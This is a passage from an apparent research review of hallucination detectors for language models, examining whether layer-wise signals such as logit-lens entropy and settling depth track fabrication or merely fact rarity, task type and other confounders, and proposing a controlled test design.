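The test with invented names, suggested earlier for the footballer Masahito Noto, would identify many of these guesses. It has to cover both right and wrong answers, because removing guesses only from the right ones would create a difference between the groups.

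### New entities and new relations

A detector with learned weights needs testing on subjects and relations that were not in its training data, because it may perform much worse on them. In Seo and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B, a probe predicted errors on ParaRel, a set of factual questions in several wordings, with an AUROC of 0.89, and the question-only classifier scored 0.83. When the training and test topics did not overlap, the probe fell to 0.70 and the question-only classifier to 0.58, so the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On a dataset of longer explanations, the same change shrank the lead from 0.15 to 0.07.

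A score based on a single number may transfer more easily to new topics. When the model had to answer ParaRel questions in one word, the probability of that word gave an AUROC of 0.69 with the original split and 0.73 with new topics. Settling layers might be similarly robust, since a threshold on one number leaves little room for memorising topics. But the threshold could fail on a relation whose answers all settle later.

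Other results on transfer are mixed. When Darshan and colleagues trained their detector for diffusion models on two datasets and tested it on a third, its average AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.748. Kazei found that a correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B, when applied to other datasets, kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs.

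A detector that succeeds on new relations may still be detecting rarity. An obscure person's name is unfamiliar whether the question is about their birthplace or their employer, so a detector of unfamiliar names would transfer very well. Testing on new relations rules out memorised topics and templates, but researchers still need to compare answers of equal popularity.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

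Questions about invented subjects seem to isolate fabrication, since a model cannot have stored the capital of a country that does not exist. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones. At layer 25 of 26, the entropy of the logit lens's top five predictions separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.913. A trained probe separated them perfectly from layer 5 onwards.

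An invented name is also as rare as a name can be, so these scores could reflect rarity rather than the model recognising fabrication. Galeone and colleagues found that one attention head that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. They conclude that the signal tracks how well the model knows an entity, but it could equally track how familiar the name is. Spelling also partly distinguishes invented entities from real ones. The length of the vector for the entity's name, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly.

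Adding correctly answered questions about obscure real subjects would make the test much more informative by showing whether those answers settle more like answers about famous subjects or invented ones. The invented names should resemble the obscure ones in nationality and number of tokens, which is easy to do by recombining real first names and surnames.

Refusals would complicate this comparison, as evasive replies complicated Jiang and colleagues' results. In Kazei's study, nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The comparison should include only replies that name an entity, and the results should give the share of refusals in each group. If a model refuses most questions about invented subjects, the few answers it gives may not be typical.

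### Controlling too much and selecting on the result

More controls do not always make a comparison fairer. As explained earlier, holding a model's own error rate constant can hide a perfect detector of missing knowledge. Controlling for an answer's final probability raises a similar issue. Missing knowledge may make a prediction unstable and also lower its final probability. Comparing only answers with equal final probability would then remove part of the effect of missing knowledge on the trajectory. This control is appropriate for testing whether a trajectory improves prediction beyond the final probability alone, but not for testing whether fabrication makes predictions unstable.

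Restricting a study to facts that the model knows can also distort the results. Studies usually keep only facts that the model recalls correctly every time. The facts about obscure subjects that pass this test are probably the most strongly stored, because the model would get a weakly stored one wrong at least once. Predictions for these facts may therefore settle at the same depth as predictions for famous facts, even if those for most rare facts that the model knows settle later.

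A looser test, which accepts a single right answer, has the opposite weakness. A model has stored fewer of the obscure facts, so the obscure group will contain more lucky guesses than the popular group. The two groups then differ in how the model arrived at its answers as well as in popularity. Running the analysis with both a strict and a loose test would show whether the conclusion depends on which test is used.

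### A minimal test

The following design uses only existing tools. It needs a model whose layers can be inspected, preferably one with public training text.

1. Choose the measure and the threshold in advance on a separate set of questions. Use the settling layer of the first answer token that the model actually produces, under both the logit lens and the tuned lens.
2. Select a few one-step relations in which many subjects share the same answers, such as birthplaces or nationalities. Use the same wording for every subject within a relation.
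3. Sort subjects by how often the training text links them with their answers, or by page views if that text is unavailable. Run a small pilot, then collect enough questions for at least 200 right answers in the rarest group.
4. Label each output as a right answer, a wrong entity or an evasive reply, and leave out evasive replies. Use invented names to identify probable guesses, and report results with and without them.
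5. Compare right answers about obscure and popular subjects that have the same answer. This measures the delay from rarity alone.
6. Compare right and wrong answers within each combination of popularity group, relation and answer. Report every group's AUROC, the share of right rare answers flagged and the share of wrong popular answers missed.
7. Separate associated errors from the other wrong answers by blocking attention to the subject, and do not count them as fabrications.
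8. Add the settling layer to a baseline with popularity, question features and final probability, and measure the gain on new subjects and relations.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, as in Kirin's evaluation, because answers to the same question are not independent. Questions about the same subject should be resampled together.

Steps 5 and 6 test the two explanations separately, so their results can occur in any combination:

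| Do right answers about rare subjects settle later? | Do wrong answers settle later within groups? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Instability is a sign of missing knowledge |
| Yes | No | Instability is a sign of rarity |
| Yes | Yes | Both contribute, and the two differences give their relative sizes |
| No | No | Any pooled correlation comes from something else, such as the mix of relations or answers |

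A "no" counts only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a difference that would matter in practice. If the second column changes from "yes" to "no" when associated errors replace the other wrong answers, that would be the clearest evidence that the signal reflects fabrication rather than error in general.

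## What published detectors have ruled out

Developers of hallucination detectors usually use a simpler design than this one. They measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones on standard benchmarks, and whether it beats earlier detectors. A good result rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether the detector responds to fabrication or to rare facts, hard questions, long answers or unusual words.

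### Four detectors and their scores

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reads three vectors at every layer: what the attention heads add, what the MLP adds, and the residual stream. It applies the logit lens to each and keeps only the entropy of the resulting prediction. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so this gives 96 numbers per answer, which a small neural network uses to classify the answer.

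*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the tokens each layer attends to with the tokens whose vectors its update points towards. If the two match, attention probably drives the update, and if they diverge, the MLP probably contributes more. The classifier uses this divergence from every layer.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) measures how far the vector turns between neighbouring layers. PoP never converts the vectors into predictions, and a large turn need not change the top-ranked token. Its classifier also receives a summary of the vectors, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the turning.

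ReDeEP (2025) is a hallucination detector for answers that draw on a supplied document. It combines attention to the document with a Jensen-Shannon divergence between the states before and after each MLP. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues re-examined it in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025).

| Detector | Models | Datasets | AUROC | Popularity, difficulty, answer length or token type controlled in the main results? |
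|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B | HaluEval, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA, TriviaQA | 0.81 to 0.94 | No |
| ICR Probe | The same three | HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA | 0.73 to 0.84 | No |
| PoP | Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA, HaluEval 2.0 | 0.755 and 0.746 | No |
| ReDeEP | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth | 0.73 to 0.82 | No, but Dubanowska and colleagues separated the tasks |

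Yang and colleagues ruled out some technical explanations for their detector's lead over the ICR Probe. A simple linear classifier on their entropies still beat the ICR Probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the neural network is not the reason for the lead. Giving the classifier three copies of the residual stream's entropy barely helped, so the number of inputs isn't the reason either. The size of the lead is less certain. Their Gemma scores for the ICR Probe match the originally published ones to four decimal places, which would be surprising for a fresh run. Their own detector averages 0.909 in the main results but 0.869 in an appendix.

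PoP's scores are less precise. Badu tested it on about 123 questions, 15% of TruthfulQA's 817. With one answer per question, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so PoP's lead of 0.007 over a separate fact-checking model could easily be chance. Badu also paraphrased the material and changed its style, which lowered the AUROC by at most 2.4 points. Style is therefore unlikely to explain PoP's scores, but the test can't rule out rare facts or multi-step questions, because paraphrasing doesn't change how rare a fact is or how many steps a question takes.

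### Answers that the model did not write

TriLens computes its entropies while the model reads a finished text. In HaluEval, another language model wrote the wrong answers on purpose. SQuAD2.0's labels, which Yang and colleagues use directly, mark whether a passage answers a question. Neither dataset's labels record whether the model under test would have made something up.

This matters because a fabrication has to be an answer the model produced itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that entropy can rise when the model retrieves the right token but the supplied text forces a wrong one. If so, the detector responds to a conflict between the supplied text and a fact the model has learned. The effect might even be largest for famous facts, the opposite of what either explanation of instability predicts.

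### Best layers that change with the dataset

Yang and colleagues also tested the residual stream's entropy one layer at a time. The table gives the best layer, counting from 1, and its AUROC.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Layer 22, 0.63 | Layer 11, 0.73 | Layer 2, 0.70 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Layer 5, 0.73 | Layer 12, 0.75 | Layer 3, 0.75 |
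| HotpotQA | Layer 28, 0.76 | Layer 32, 0.86 | Layer 41, 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | Layer 28, 0.72 | Layer 32, 0.83 | Layer 41, 0.80 |

On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best single measurement for Qwen and Llama is the logit lens entropy after the last layer. This is the entropy of the model's actual output, so it can be computed without looking inside the network. Earlier layers still improve detection. For Llama on TriviaQA, adding the residual stream's entropy at every layer raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, and also adding the attention and MLP entropies raises it to 0.89.

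Gemma's best layers on HaluEval and SQuAD2.0 are suspiciously early. They are the second and third of 42, long before the steps at which Geva and colleagues found models extracting an answer. An AUROC of 0.70 or 0.75 at these layers probably reflects the words in the text, such as how common they are. A classifier given only the words of the answer would test this inference.

Because the best layer varies between datasets, a threshold chosen at one depth on one dataset may fail on another. This variation doesn't show that the signal is confounded, because a real sign of fabrication could also appear at different depths in different tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal appears earlier when the prompt contains a passage and later when the model has to rely on memory. HotpotQA fits this explanation poorly, because they count it as a passage-based task but its best layers are at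 or near the end. Even a constant best layer would not have ruled out confounding, since rarity could raise entropy at the same depth in every dataset.

TriLens also tested a more direct measure of settling, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one. In one model, apparently Llama-3-8B, the divergence scored 0.76 to 0.89 on the four datasets, while the entropies scored 0.89 to 0.94. Adding it to the entropies changed the average score by less than 0.001. It did worst on HaluEval, where intermediate predictions had already converged on the final one for both right and wrong answers. TriLens's success therefore seems to come mostly from how uncertain each layer's prediction is, and much less from how late the predictions converge.

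### A task that predicts the errors

RAGTruth, the dataset used to score ReDeEP, mixes three tasks: answering questions about a passage, summarising, and writing text from structured data. Llama-2 7B makes unsupported claims far more often when writing from structured data than in the other two tasks, so Dubanowska and colleagues scored ReDeEP on each task separately.

| Task (Llama-2 7B) | Responses with hallucinations | ReDeEP's AUROC |
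|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 |
| All tasks together | | 0.73 |

They then built a classifier that labels every response to the structured-data task as a hallucination and every other response as sound. It scored 0.71. A probe on the model's last layer could also identify that task perfectly, so a detector that uses internal vectors could use this shortcut. Most of ReDeEP's apparent success could come from it.

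The confounder here is the type of task, so the result is not direct evidence about rare facts. It does show on real data that a detector can score well on pooled data while performing near chance within groups. A linear probe still found some signal within the three tasks, scoring 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.80 on all of them together.

Five detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth performed close to chance on SQuAD, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55. TriLens did much better in its own tests, where Yang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. It averaged 0.85, compared with 0.91 on the dataset it was trained on. The ICR Probe scored at least 0.66 in similar tests by its developers.

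The studies used different tests as well as different detectors. TriLens was transferred only between question-answering datasets, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. SAPLMA, an older probe of internal vectors, was tested in both studies and averaged 0.68 in Yang and colleagues' tests but 0.55 when transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD. Good transfer makes it less likely that a detector relies on quirks of a single dataset. Like transfer to new relations, though, it provides little evidence about the role of rarity.

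### What else moves a detector's score

A detector can also respond to faults other than a false claim. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three measures that summarise the internal vectors or attention patterns at one layer:

- The hidden score measures the volume that the tokens' vectors span.
- Matrix entropy measures how evenly those vectors spread over different directions.
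- The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct templated answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and word counts. A correct answer might state that 46 × 53 is 2438. They then altered the answers in five ways and measured how well each score separated altered answers from correct ones. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, with the three subjects pooled and the best layer chosen for each figure.

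| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Added doubt, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three measures respond more to irrelevance than to a wrong number. The hidden score and attention score also react strongly to missing text, although both formulas divide by the number of tokens, so this division is not enough to control for length. A benchmark whose wrong answers tend to be irrelevant or incomplete could give these measures high scores without testing whether they detect factual errors.

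Pooling the subjects also hid a real signal. The hidden score reached 0.92 for large errors in multiplication but only 0.57 across all subjects, because its typical value varied so much by subject. The best layers were 30 or 31 for multiplication but between 14 and 16 in most of the history and counting tests.

Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with nearby alternatives. For the answer 2438, they computed the score again with 2433, 2436, 2437, 2439, 2440 and 2443 in its place, then measured how far the original stood out. For the hidden score, this raised the pooled AUROC on small errors from 0.56 to 0.96. Confounding can therefore hide a signal as well as create one, and comparing answers to the same question can recover it.

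However, the 0.96 may not carry over to a model's own errors. The researchers supplied the wrong numbers here, and the model may often have ranked the right one higher. A number the model made up itself would be its top prediction, so it might stand out from its neighbours just as a correct one does.

### Wrong answers when the facts are known

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, checked separately whether models knew the facts they needed. Their dataset, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both, then a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a physicist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether each man had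 received the prize.

Models often chose the wrong person even when they correctly answered separate questions about both facts. Such cases made up 36% to 80% of the errors across eight settings of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. These errors are not fabrications in the narrow sense, and missing facts cannot explain them.

Hu and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ICR Probe scored 0.573 on questions where the model knew both facts and 0.569 on all questions, far below its 0.73 to 0.84 on the original benchmarks. SAPLMA scored 0.671 and 0.657 on the same two sets. Checking the answer against both scientists' full profiles scored 0.926 and 0.987, so the errors are easy to find with outside evidence.

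The score of 0.573 on the "known" group doesn't refute the idea that the ICR Probe detects fabrication, because even a perfect fabrication detector would miss errors the model makes when it knows the facts. The 0.569 on the full set is harder to reconcile with that idea, since that set includes questions for which the model lacked at least one fact. But the model only had to choose between two names in the prompt, which left it little to invent. The "known" group may also include some lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random would get both yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time.

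The drop may have occurred because Scientist QA removes many shortcuts, since every question has the same form and every answer is one of two scientists. Fame could still help a detector, because errors were less common in all eight settings when at least one of the two scientists ranked in the top 1% for fame. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. Hu and colleagues did not report this check for Llama, so it is unclear whether the ICR Probe had the same cue and failed to use it.

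### Countries that do not exist

Invented entities seem to offer the opposite case, in which a model certainly has no stored fact. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about the capital of "Norlandia" and about "Pyrithanium" and the "Zumareth Protocol", among others, and compared these with real subjects. Several signals separated the two groups well, and two of them, a trained probe and a single attention head, did so perfectly.

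Norlandia differs from France in at least three ways. The model has no capital stored for it, has rarely if ever seen the name, and probably has to assemble the name from fragments. All three differences favour the same result, so a detector that responded only to missing facts, only to unfamiliar names or only to odd spelling could score perfectly. Testing more names like Norlandia would make the score more precise but wouldn't show which difference the detector responds to.

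Galeone and colleagues' other questions break up this combination. Twenty are about obscure real subjects, such as the capital of Nauru, and Gemma answered all of them correctly. Ten more are about real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu. If a detector flagged Nauru as well as Norlandia, it would be responding to the name, even though Gemma could answer the question about Nauru. The attention head also separated obscure real subjects from common ones, but Galeone and colleagues do not state whether that test used these 20 questions.

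Galeone and colleagues argue that this separation makes a purely superficial cue unlikely, since both groups are real. The separation does suggest that the detector isn't just recognising invented words, but the detector could still be responding to unfamiliar names.

### Usefulness without a clean explanation

A detector may be worth using even if rarity explains much of its score, because it can help an organisation that can check only some of a model's answers find more errors. In the earlier invented example, where settling carried no information beyond popularity, checking 300 flagged answers would find about 200 errors, compared with about 150 for 300 answers chosen at random.

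A trajectory also has practical advantages over page views. To look up page views, someone first has to identify the question's subject, and many questions, such as how to remove a stain, have no suitable one. Reading the layers takes little extra time. Badu reports that PoP slows the model by 1.2%, whereas sampling five answers to measure their disagreement makes it five times slower. But reading the model's final probabilities takes just as little time, so a trajectory has to improve on them too.

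In Cheang and colleagues' tests, page views alone had an AUROC of 0.87 on the most common kind of error in Llama-3-8B, close to TriLens's 0.89 on TriviaQA for the same family of model. The two figures come from different questions and can't be compared directly, but they show why a high AUROC is not enough to rule out rare facts as the explanation.

The missing experiment would take fairly little work with TriLens, whose code is public. Researchers could have Llama-3-8B write its own answers to TriviaQA and fit a baseline from page views, the text of the question, the length and first token of the answer, and the entropy of the final prediction. They would then add the entropies from the earlier layers. If the AUROC rose on subjects absent from training by more than chance could explain, the earlier layers would add useful information beyond popularity and the other easy cues. Testing the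 claim about fabrication would still require the comparison of equally obscure subjects described earlier.
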